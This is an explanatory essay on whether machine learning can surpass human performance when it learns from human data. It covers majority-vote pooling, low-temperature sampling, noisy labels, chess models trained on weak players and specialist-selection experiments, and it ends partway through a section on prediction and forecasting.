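# The argument that machine learning cannot exceed human intelligence because it has no superhuman examples to learn from

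## The argument, its three versions and the terms it uses

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs. People supply data and a general procedure, which the computer uses to learn how to do a task. For most well-known systems, the data came from people. The large language models behind chatbots, for instance, learned from books, websites and computer code. Some people infer that machines can at best match humans, because machines learn from examples and humans have only human-level examples to give.

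In conversation, people usually make this argument about language models. Humans wrote the text on the internet and the models learn from it, so, they argue, the models cannot exceed human knowledge. On this view, if nobody has proved some hard theorem, the text contains no proof of it, and a model can learn to predict the text without finding one. The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

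1. A learner can reach a level of performance only if its training examples show that level.
2. The examples come from humans, who cannot supply superhuman ones.
3. Therefore no machine learner can reach superhuman performance.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Suppose a machine reached superhuman performance at some task. The first premise implies that its training examples show superhuman performance, and the second implies that they do not, so there is no such machine. In symbols, let h be the level of the best human at a task, let R(m, x) mean that machine m reaches level x, and let S(m, x) mean that m's training examples show level x. The first premise is that R(m, x) implies S(m, x) for every m and x. The second is that S(m, x) is false whenever x > h. It follows that R(m, x) is false whenever x > h.

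The argument's success therefore depends entirely on its premises. They are easier to refute than they look, because they cover every machine and every task. One machine that beats every human at one task, after learning from human-level examples or from none, is enough to refute the first premise.

### Training, examples and rewards

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss, a score that measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones its makers want. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text in this way.

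A loss of this kind has no term for quality. If a chess player in the data blunders, the model lowers its loss by predicting the blunder. This is probably much of the reason people find the argument persuasive.

In training data, a demonstration is an example of someone performing the task, such as a chess move, a written proof or a radiologist's verdict on a scan. An outcome label is an answer determined by facts rather than opinion, such as the biopsy result that shows whether the radiologist was right. Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce the behaviour found in demonstrations. Base models are trained this way on a vast scale.

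In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, compares this to operant conditioning in psychology and notes that the person who trains the model sets the reward. Humans therefore still supply the goal, but a person can set a goal without having the skill to reach it. The score often comes from a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an attempt succeeded, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game.

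AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, combines most of these pieces. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that it started with demonstrations, around a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years. Reinforcement learning then generated a hundred million more, with a formal proving system as the verifier.

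Superhuman performance means doing a given task better than every human, and superhuman intelligence means doing so across nearly all intellectual tasks. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine with this general ability, one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) quotes his definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher standard. It requires a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in virtually every field. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

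A machine that matches the best specialist in every field but exceeds none of them falls between the narrow and the general cases. The first premise permits such a machine, because human examples show the level it reaches on each task. No living person comes near that breadth, and Genewein and colleagues think such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. So even if the argument were sound, it would leave room for a machine far more capable overall than any single human.

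### Two senses of "example"

A hospital that wants a model to find cancer in scans could collect ten thousand scans with either the radiologists' verdicts or the biopsy results. The argument goes wrong by calling both collections "examples", as most people would.

The verdicts are demonstrations. They show a level of skill, that of the radiologists, mistakes included. If "example" means this, the first premise is tempting: it is hard to see how a model could copy its way to a skill that nobody in the data has. The second premise is then close to true by definition, since no human's demonstration can be better than every human's. (Even so there are exceptions. The internet contains games between chess programs that no human can beat.)

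Biopsy results are examples only in a wider sense, as data that bear on the task. They don't show a level of skill, because a biopsy result is not a reading of the scan. A scan can carry the correct label even if every radiologist who looked at it got it wrong. In this wider sense, the first premise can at most mean that a learner needs some information about the task, which nobody denies and which doesn't limit the learner to the human level. The second premise also fails, because a hospital staffed by humans has supplied data that can be used to correct its best experts.

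So no single meaning of "example" makes both premises true for all of machine learning. The argument seems to work because people use the wide sense when they accept that machines learn from examples, and the narrow sense when they accept that humans can supply only human-level ones. Using the narrow sense throughout leads to a much more limited but still interesting conclusion, which applies only to machines that learn from demonstrations and nothing else.

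### Three versions

Once the senses are apart, at least three different claims come into view:

- (a) No machine learning of any kind can pass the human level.
- (b) Imitation learning alone cannot pass it.
- (c) Training stops improving a model once humans can no longer judge its work.

Version (a) implies (b), but (b) can be true while (a) is false. AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and became better than any human player, refutes (a) but not (b), because it did not learn by imitation. Version (c) moves the limit from what humans can do to what they can recognise, which is usually higher, since many people who could never write a good novel can tell a good one from a bad one.

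### Who comes close to the strongest version

It is hard to find anyone who defends (a) in print without qualification. Roitblat comes fairly close for one class of systems. He argues that current and foreseeable generative models cannot reach general intelligence because of their "anthropogenic debt", meaning their dependence on work humans have already done. He lists seventeen human contributions, including the training data, the number and types of layers in the network, the choice of problems, the feedback for reinforcement learning and the prompt. The only machine contribution he lists is adjusting parameters.

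Roitblat illustrates this with a study of diagnosis that compared doctors, some of whom had the help of a language model, with the model alone. He points out that the researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt used when the model worked alone, while the doctors using the model wrote theirs in a few minutes. He credits the difference between the groups to the people who wrote the better prompt.

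The list is fair, but it is less clear what follows from it. An engineer can choose the number of layers without knowing the answer to any problem the network will later solve. Of the seventeen items, only the training data, the human feedback and perhaps the prompt carry any level of skill at the task. The dependence on training data is the first premise again, and the dependence on feedback is version (c). Roitblat gives no reason to think that the other items impose a ceiling. He is also asking a different question, whether machines can handle the full range of human problems, and he readily grants that narrow AI does very well on problems that people have structured for it. He thinks general intelligence will take inventions nobody has made yet, but he does not rule it out.

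His more specific claim concerns insight problems, which people solve by seeing the problem in a new way rather than by moving step by step towards the goal. His example is the mutilated checkerboard, a board of 64 squares with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The question is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying arrangements one after another could take a very long time. The insight is that a domino always covers one square of each colour, while the removed corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The dominoes therefore cannot cover the board, and the same reasoning applies to boards of any size. Roitblat says that today's models can report solutions like this because people have written about them online, but that they could not solve an insight problem whose answer nobody yet knows.

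Later results have contradicted that prediction. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. Both problems had been open, so there was no published answer to report. Roitblat could reply that a correct proof does not reveal how the machine found it, and he rightly warns that inferring the method from the success is a logical fallacy. But the argument here concerns the level of performance, which is judged by the result.

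Samadi and Schuppert (2025), in *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks*, argue for a similar limit from the mathematics of data. Their main case is intensive care, where each patient's condition depends on so many interacting quantities that past records rarely contain a close match. They hold that AI algorithms can interpolate (fill in between cases they have seen) but cannot extrapolate beyond those cases without prior knowledge of which features of the data matter. If humans supply the features, they write, "the AI can never surpass human expertise", since humans must already know them. If the system finds the features in the data, no one can be certain that they hold outside it.

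Both halves of this dilemma are weaker than they sound. People can know which measurements matter and still combine them badly. Every Go player knows the rules and what counts as winning, yet AlphaGo beat the best of them. Doctors do not have certainty either. A system in this position needs some way to test its guesses on new cases, and Samadi and Schuppert's objection concerns a system that works "solely on the available data". Interpolation alone would be enough to exceed human performance on cases that resemble old ones, since Samadi and Schuppert accept that a model with the whole record would do much better there than human decision-makers, who forget things and learn slowly.

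Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also conclude that machines will never match human intelligence, but they make a different argument, based on the complexity of the brain.

### The case against imitation alone

Version (b) has more prominent supporters. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In their 2025 paper, they write that imitating humans "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics". The hedges "in isolation", "likely" and "many" matter because Silver and Sutton expect machines to become superhuman. They think the data will have to come from the machine's own experience.

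They give two main reasons. One is that high-quality human data is running out. This may be so, but a shortage of text would slow progress whether or not the first premise were true. The other is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond present human understanding, so existing data cannot contain them. This is the first premise restricted to discoveries. But a theorem that nobody has written down may still be derivable from what people have written, and mathematicians regularly prove new theorems this way. Experiments are needed to show whether a machine trained only by imitation can do the same.

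Silver has since acted on this view by leaving Google DeepMind and starting Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided a wonderful shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. Physics World (2025) reported that he had made a similar point to an audience in Heidelberg, saying that giving a machine the knowledge humans already have leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*,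 he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Both men now have a financial interest in (b), though they held the view long before that.

Silver's best-known illustration is a thought experiment in which a large language model is sent back to a world that believes the earth is flat. He told WIRED that unless the model can interact with the real world, it will remain a flat-earther, even if it keeps improving its own code. This seems right as an illustration of how copying preserves a shared error, but it is weaker as a proof that the error is inescapable. The writings of such a world would presumably also mention ships that vanish hull first and the round shadow on the moon during an eclipse, and a careful reader could work out from these records that the majority was wrong. It is much harder to say whether a model that learns to predict text would do the same.

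Other writers hold (b) in similar terms. *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (2025) puts the limit of then-current reasoning models at the highest level of human expertise in any given field. It allows that strong pattern recognition could in theory take them further, but considers real breakthroughs unlikely with that technology, mainly because the models are poor at combining familiar pieces in new ways. It proposes a remedy close to Silver and Sutton's, in which models interact with an environment and pursue measurable goals. The 2026 proofs count against its forecast about breakthroughs, but they do not settle (b), because the systems that produced them relied on much more than imitation.

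Genewein and colleagues give a more cautious version of the argument, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's systems learn mostly from concepts that humans have already formed, so they may lack the ability to form new ones from raw data, which has been a large part of scientific progress. Overcoming the barrier might require a change of method, such as more learning by interaction. Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier's size as an open question and note that many fast copies of a system working together might get far beyond the human level even if each copy stayed near it.

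### When the judges fall behind

Silver and Sutton also hold a form of (c). In much of the training of language models, a person rates an answer or picks the best of several. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement because the person decides before anyone has seen the consequences of the answer. They say it usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the system gets no reward for finding a better strategy if the human rater does not appreciate it.

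This objection applies only to some kinds of human feedback. In one of their examples, an expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it. A person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty supplies what they call a grounded reward, one that measures an effect in the world. The eater may know nothing about baking, but a system could learn from many such eaters to bake better than the expert. So the ceiling in (c), if there is one, comes from relying on judgements that people make in advance.

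The consequences of much important work take too long to appear, or people cannot agree on how to measure them. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of difficulty an "evaluation problem". Improvement needs feedback that is plentiful, covers general intelligence and still works when the system is better than its evaluators. Without such feedback, they write, progress may stall or degenerate. They regard the problem as unsolved but do not claim it is unsolvable.

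*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) separates the source of the evidence for scoring an attempt from the source of the tasks and environments. It then uses a five-level scale to track which of these humans still have to provide. The framework deliberately leaves out the human knowledge that a model absorbed earlier from its training text. This usefully corrects Roitblat's way of counting, since a system can get nearly everything it starts with from people and still need nothing from them to take its next step. The paper concludes that removing human supervision guarantees neither general intelligence nor reliable improvement.

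### Pupils and evolution

An obvious reply to the first premise is that pupils surpass their teachers. If a learner could never exceed the level of its examples, the best of each generation could at most equal the best of the one before, and humans would still know only what the first humans knew. Evolution is an even clearer counterexample, because it produced human intelligence with no intelligent example to copy.

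Defenders of the premise can fairly reply that neither case involved examples alone. The young chess player loses games and finds out which ideas were bad. The physicist runs an experiment and gets a different number from the one predicted. In evolution, organisms with worse traits left fewer descendants. Silver and Sutton make the same point by imagining a machine that copied human reasoning at different times. It might have explained a physical problem by spirits 5,000 years ago, by God 1,000 years ago, by Newton's mechanics 300 years ago and by quantum mechanics 50 years ago. To get from each explanation to the next, people had to form hypotheses, run experiments and change their minds based on the results.

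This answer, however, replaces the first premise with a different one, that a learner can surpass its examples only if it also gets feedback from the world. The new premise doesn't support (a), because machines can get such feedback too, from a lost game, a rejected proof or a biopsy. It supports (b) but doesn't prove it, since pure imitation has no such feedback by definition, but pupils, who did have feedback, may not have needed it for every gain. A pupil whose two teachers make different mistakes might surpass both just by comparing what they taught. The questions to settle are therefore where a machine can get information that lets it surpass the people it learns from, and how far each source can take it.

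## Learning from many people: the limit on exact copying and how pooling passes it

A language model learns from millions of people, and whether it can do better than all of them depends on how it picks its answers. If it gives each answer exactly as often as they do, it cannot beat the best of them, so to that extent the first premise is right. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved this limit in *Transcendence* and then showed that a small change in how the model picks answers is enough to get past it. Transcendence here means that a model scores higher than every source of its training data.

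### The limit on exact copying

The proof uses an idealised set-up in which k people face the same questions. For each question, one of them, chosen at random, supplies the answer that goes into the training data. Every possible answer has a score. The model gets unlimited data and can fit any pattern in it.

Under these conditions, training pushes the model towards the average of its sources. Suppose players in some chess position choose move A 70% of the time and move B 30%. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61. If it gives A a probability of 0.99, its average loss rises to about 1.39, because the loss is large whenever a player chooses B. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the players' frequencies, so an ideally trained model behaves like a source drawn at random for each question.

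The rest is arithmetic. If the sources' average scores are R₁ to Rₖ, the model's average score is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k,

and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Three players who find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time produce a model that finds it 60% of the time.

The limit depends heavily on its assumptions. The sources have equal weight on every question, they all face the same range of questions, and anything that might come up in the test has some chance of appearing in the training data. The model also uses ordinary sampling, so if it assigns an answer a probability of 0.8, it gives that answer 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that without equal weighting, a model might pass the limit even with ordinary sampling, for instance if the better source on each question counted for more.

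The proof also scores each answer separately, so a model can stay within the proof's limit on each answer and still beat its sources on a task that takes several. Suppose a puzzle takes two correct moves in a row. One player always finds the first move and never the second, and another does the reverse, so neither ever solves it. A model that copies both equally gets each move right half the time, which is no better than either player's average over the two moves, but it solves a quarter of the puzzles.

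### Picking the most probable answer

The more important way to get past this limit is to change the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its output. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches one.

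Take a chess position with five legal moves, and suppose that every player finds the best one 40% of the time. In one crowd of players the errors spread evenly, so each wrong move gets 15%. In another crowd, 50% of the choices fall on a single tempting mistake and the other three wrong moves share the last 10%. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly then finds the best move this often:

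| Temperature | Errors spread evenly | Half choose the same wrong move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary sampling) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 29% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two crowds are equally good at chess, so whether the model ends up perfect or hopeless depends only on whether the members of a crowd make the same mistakes.

So at a temperature near zero, the model in effect gives the most popular answer among its sources. Zhang and colleagues prove that if these answers score higher on average than the best source, the model achieves transcendence at every temperature up to some threshold above zero.

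The votes can all come from one person. Zhang and colleagues consider a player who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. The random moves are spread across the options, so the best move remains the most common, and a model that always picks the most common move outplays its only teacher. They also consider specialists who each master one kind of position and guess in all others. With ten such specialists and five legal moves, the right move gets 28% of the choices in any position (10% from the specialist who knows it and 18% from lucky guesses), and each wrong move gets 18%. Each specialist finds the best move 28% of the time overall, while a model that always picks the most popular move finds it every time. This depends on the other nine specialists guessing evenly. If they all favored the same wrong move, they would outvote the one who knew the right one.

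### Juries

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows and approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a jury of 11, 93% in a jury of 51 and 98% in a jury of 101.

*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001), the source of these figures, extended the theorem to choices among many options. This is the version that matters for a language model, which usually has far more than two words or moves to choose from. Voters don't have to be right more than half the time, as long as each is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. With five options, if each voter picks the right one 35% of the time and the most popular wrong one 20% of the time,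 a vote among 101 people gets it right about 97% of the time. When the lead is thin, the vote needs many more people. If voters choose the right option 21% of the time and each of its nearest rivals 20%, the right option is the sole winner only 24% of the time with 101 voters and 31% with 301.

The weak point of pooling is its assumption that people's mistakes are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never meet may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. Such common causes usually make people right or wrong together. *Jury Theorems* therefore rejects the conclusion that a huge group is infallible, but keeps the more modest one that larger groups tend to do better. Voters who are right on most questions can still be mostly wrong on a class of misleading ones, and on those questions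 a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 80 of them, each person has a 60% chance of being right, and on the other 20, a common misconception cuts this to 20%. Each person scores 52 on average. If the group gives its most popular answer to each question, and that answer is right on the 80 ordinary questions but is the misconception on the other 20, the group scores 80. Pooling raises the score by 28 points, but adding more voters of the same kind won't raise it further.

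### Labels that are mostly wrong

Work on noisy labels shows how pooling happens even though most questions in a real training set appear only once. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) shows that the quality of the training labels does not put an upper bound on the performance of the trained network. The paper begins from the intuition that it should, which is very close to the first premise.

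They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and corrupted some of the labels. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of new digits. When they changed half of the labels to a randomly chosen wrong digit, the error rose only to 2.29%. When they changed 80% of the labels, the error was 8.23%, so the network was still far more accurate than the labels it learned from.

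The network averaged out the errors by pooling the labels of similar images. Seeing the same image again would not have helped, because each image had one label, fixed before training began. But thousands of handwritten sevens look much alike, and 20% of them still carried the label 7, while each wrong digit had just under 9%, so the correct label was still the most common. At 90% corruption, all ten labels would be equally common and the network could learn nothing from them. Guan and colleagues found that the error rate rises catastrophically only once the teacher is extremely unreliable.

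The network must not learn its data too well, however. *How Does Heterogeneous Label Noise Impact Generalization in Neural Nets?* (2021) corrupted only some of the digit classes and found that accuracy on them held up until about 80% of their labels were wrong. But a larger network, if trained for too long, began to memorise the wrong labels, and a network that does this has copied its teacher's mistakes one at a time. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) gives a theorem about a similar failure and a way to repair it. When a fraction p of the labels is wrong, the first model is right only a fraction 1 − p of the time, no better than its labels. A second model that learns from the first one's predictions reaches 100% accuracy, provided that p falls within a certain range. Presumably this works because the first model's predictions are graded probabilities,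 which carry some of what it picked up from similar examples, while the raw labels do not. (A related effect, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one and outperforms it, goes by the name of weak-to-strong generalization.)

All this assumes that the teacher's errors are random, a condition Guan and colleagues attach to their result. Their main experiment used real doctors, whose errors are only partly random. The doctors graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who regraded an image later repeated the earlier grade only 70.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement was therefore noise in each doctor's own grading, which voting removes.

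Guan and colleagues went beyond an equal vote by training a network to predict what each of 31 doctors would say, then learning how much weight to give each predicted opinion. Doctors whose errors differed from everyone else's tended to gain weight, because their opinions added new information. The weighted network made fewer errors than one trained on the doctors' average opinion, which got 23.83% of the test images wrong. Answers were marked against the grade that three retinal specialists agreed on after discussion, so if all three shared a mistake, a network that repeated it would have been marked correct.

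A method can weight people sensibly without an answer key only if it has enough of them to compare. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents an imitation-learning method that estimates how skilled each demonstrator is as it learns from them. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot with two to eight low-skill demonstrators, the estimates became less accurate as the number of demonstrators fell, but the robot's performance held up fairly well.

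### Learning chess from weak players

Chess allows a more direct test of transcendence, because ratings put the model and its sources on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess, a free chess website. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received each game as a line of text, with no board, list of rules or information about the players' skill. To measure the models' strength, they had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at weakened settings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

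At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. That is a big gain for the model capped at 1000, since a player rated 1500 should take roughly 95% of the points from one rated 1000. With ordinary sampling, neither model played above its cap, as the proof predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not play above its cap at any temperature.

To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and compared each move it made at the lowest temperature with the moves it might have made under ordinary sampling. The low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, and raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The temperature mattered a lot in a few positions and hardly at all in most. This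 fits the way weak players lose, since they often play reasonably well until a single blunder decides the game. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote removes most of the blunders.

They attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is high when players spread their choices over many moves and low when they mostly choose the same one. It fell as the cap rose, so players in the stronger groups agreed with each other more, leaving fewer scattered errors for a vote to remove. They say a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players.

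This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from three data sets, and the measure covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Two models with quite different training data stopped at about the same rating, so that rating might instead be the best a network of that size can reach when playing from a line of text. A larger model trained on the same games would help to tell the two explanations apart.

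Other chess models show the same gain. Maia is a family of nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of human players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every network plays above the level it learned from. They compare playing the 1100-level network to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who average out their individual mistakes. That network's Lichess profile listed a rating of 1582 in slow games, although ratings at different speeds of play are not strictly comparable.

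These results refute the first premise if "level" means the level of a player, because no player rated above 1000 appeared in the data and the model played at around 1500. A defender could reply that "level" refers to single moves. Weak players make plenty of good moves, and the model may never have played one better than any a weak player might have found. The results don't refute that version of the premise, but it no longer supports the conclusion. Even the best humans make mistakes, so a machine that played only moves good humans play, and never made mistakes, would be better than all of them.

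Zhang and colleagues say that their results offer evidence that a model can remove errors, but not that it can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". This is because lowering the temperature, like taking a vote, can promote an answer that some people give but cannot add a new one. If no source ever makes a certain move, an exact copy gives it a probability of zero, which stays zero at every temperature.

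### Strong players and shared habits

To become superhuman at chess by pooling alone, a model would have to pool the play of very strong players and play better than they do. The evidence is less encouraging at this level. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million fast games from Lichess. Allie receives the players' ratings along with the moves, so a user can ask it to play like someone rated 2500, which is roughly grandmaster level. Against opponents of that strength, it performed at a rating of 2136 with ordinary sampling. Always picking the most probable move raised this to 2260, but it still lost three-quarters of its games against players rated above 2400.

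So the vote added about 120 rating points, and the model remained well below the people it was imitating, probably for two reasons. Strong players make fewer scattered mistakes, so a vote has less to remove. They also calculate several moves ahead, and a network that has seen only the moves they finally chose does not necessarily learn that calculation. Allie reached 2528 once its makers added a search through possible continuations. This gain did not come from pooling, but it suggests that calculation was a large part of what Allie had lacked.

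Pooling also preserves the mistakes people share. This is easy to see in Maia because each version represents a whole level of players. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, which the models predict people will play until they reach a rating of about 1500. At the lower levels the wrong move is the normal one, so pooling selects it. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than 25% of the time.

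*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for subtler habits by comparing Maia's recommendations with those of Leela, a much stronger program that learned by playing against itself. Earlier research had found that human players tend to overlook certain moves, such as retreats and moves along the edge of the board. Maia did not avoid retreats more than Leela did, but it was less likely to recommend moves along the edge, and its play showed most of the human biases the study examined. Taking a vote among players does not correct an oversight they all share.

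### Specialists who write about what they know

Outside chess, the sources are rarely equal, and they rarely all answer the same questions. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than cryptographers do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier work to such sources and distinguishes three ways a model can outperform them. Skill denoising is the vote described above. In skill selection, the model takes its answer on each topic mainly from the people who know that topic. In skill generalization, it combines pieces of knowledge from different people to answer a question that none of them could.

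Selection can happen without a low temperature if people write more about the fields they know. Suppose a test is half law and half cryptography, and a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other. Each scores 60% overall. If both write equally about everything, an exact copy also scores 60%. But if each supplies 80% of the text in their own field, the copy is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. It beats both of them with ordinary sampling because the copying limit depends on equal weighting, which no longer holds.

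Abreu and colleagues state what this requires for two experts, a and b. For a given question, let r_a be the score that a's answer earns on average, and let g_a be the probability that an answer to that question in the training data came from a. Define r_b and g_b in the same way. For transcendence, the average over the test questions must satisfy

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0.

In words, each expert must tend to write more on the questions they answer better than the other expert does. This follows from the copying model's average score on any question, which is g_a·r_a + g_b·r_b. The model beats a only if g_b(r_b − r_a) is positive on average across questions, and it beats b only if g_a(r_a − r_b) is. Adding the two inequalities gives the condition.

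The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is better at everything and also writes more about everything, the inequality holds, but the model still does worse than that expert because it also learns from the other expert's worse answers. Selection helps only when the experts are good at different things.

A model trained on people's writing can, however, correct some errors that a simple vote would keep. Most people may have the same wrong idea about a rare disease, but most of the text about that disease probably comes from doctors. The model's answer depends on how often each answer appears in its training data, so it can give the doctors' answer even though doctors are a small minority of the public. The correction fails where misinformed people write as much as informed people, which must be true of many popular subjects.

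To test this under controlled conditions, Abreu and colleagues built an imaginary world. They took a network of about 54,500 real facts linking some 25,000 people, places and other things, and had a language model replace the names with invented ones so that the facts could not have been in any model's training data. They then created artificial experts, each with its own partly wrong version of the world, and generated short paragraphs from each version. The paragraphs consisted of simple sentences, such as one naming a country's head of government. Finally, they trained a small language model on the paragraphs and tested it on completing true sentences about the imaginary world.

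In the denoising test, each expert had only 20% of the facts right. With 100 experts, the model completed over 80% of the sentences correctly when it picked its most probable answer. With ordinary sampling it stayed close to 20%, consistent with the copying limit. The improvement follows from the test's design. The program drew each expert's errors separately and at random, so about twenty of the hundred experts give the true answer to any question, while the other eighty scatter over many different wrong ones. The errors of real people who were wrong about 80% of a subject would be much less scattered.

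The selection test divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different strengths. A setting called α controlled how far the experts stuck to what they knew. With α at 1, an expert who is right about 90% of one area and 5% of another writes down 90% of the facts that come up in the first area and 5% of those in the second. With α at 0.8, the figures are 92% and 24%, so much more of the writing is about the area the expert knows poorly. The model's accuracy rose steadily with α. With enough experts, it came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert had only a small fraction of the facts right (1% in one version of the test and 10% in another).

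Selection could let a machine that learns from humans become the one described earlier, which matches the best specialist in every field but exceeds none of them. On an exam that covers a hundred fields equally, a specialist who scores 90% in one field and 30% in the others would total just under 31%, while the machine would total 90%. That is superhuman performance on the whole exam, though a team of one hundred specialists would equal it. People who say that machines cannot exceed human intelligence usually have a single field in mind, but many practical problems look more like the whole exam because they involve several fields and no team of specialists is available.

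### Questions that nobody in the data could answer

In both of these tests, someone in the data knew the answer to each question, but in the generalization test no one did. Its questions took two steps, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. One expert knew who wrote the film and another knew which award that person had won, but no expert knew both. The training data also included two-step questions so that the model could learn the format, but only ones that a single expert could answer.

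Abreu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a model to manage this. The model could memorise every two-step answer in the training data, or it could store the single facts and learn a rule for chaining them. Memorising takes one entry per two-step example, while chaining takes one entry per single fact plus a fixed amount of storage for the rule. Once there are enough two-step examples, chaining is the simpler solution, and a learner biased towards simple solutions will find it. The rule will then also work for pairs of facts that no expert ever put together.

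The results from the actual model, which had a billion parameters, only partly fit this prediction. After training on 80,000 two-step examples, it answered 34% of the new questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so its main difficulty was combining them. According to the theory, 80,000 examples against 54,500 facts should have made chaining the simpler solution, unless the rule itself was very complex. Evidently, real training follows simplicity less closely than the theory assumes. Adding two-step examples steadily improved the score, but the experts could supply no more. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the score from 34% to 37%, while rewording the two-step examples made no difference. In early trials, larger models did little better.

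Letting the model write down the middle step helped much more. It got over 60% right when it named the screenwriter before naming the award. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into selection, since each step is a question that some expert could answer. A model that can do this reliably, and for more than two steps, could reach answers far beyond anything its sources knew. Reinforcement learning is one way to train a model to attempt this.

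Even the 34% is a bigger problem for the first premise than the chess results are. The good chess moves were all somewhere in the data, whereas no expert here could have given the right answers, and the model still produced many of them. The experts did, however, supply every fact the answers depended on. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover "skill discovery", and none of their tests required a fact missing from the imaginary experts' combined knowledge.

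## Why predicting what people write can demand more than writing it

The imaginary experts in those tests wrote down only what they already believed. Real people also write down things they have just found out, such as a football score, a lab result or this morning's weather, which many of them could not have predicted. A model that learns to predict their text has to predict the score without having seen the match. To do that well, it may need forecasting ability that the writer lacks.

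### How training rewards a good forecast

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the logarithmic loss described earlier over all the tokens in a text.

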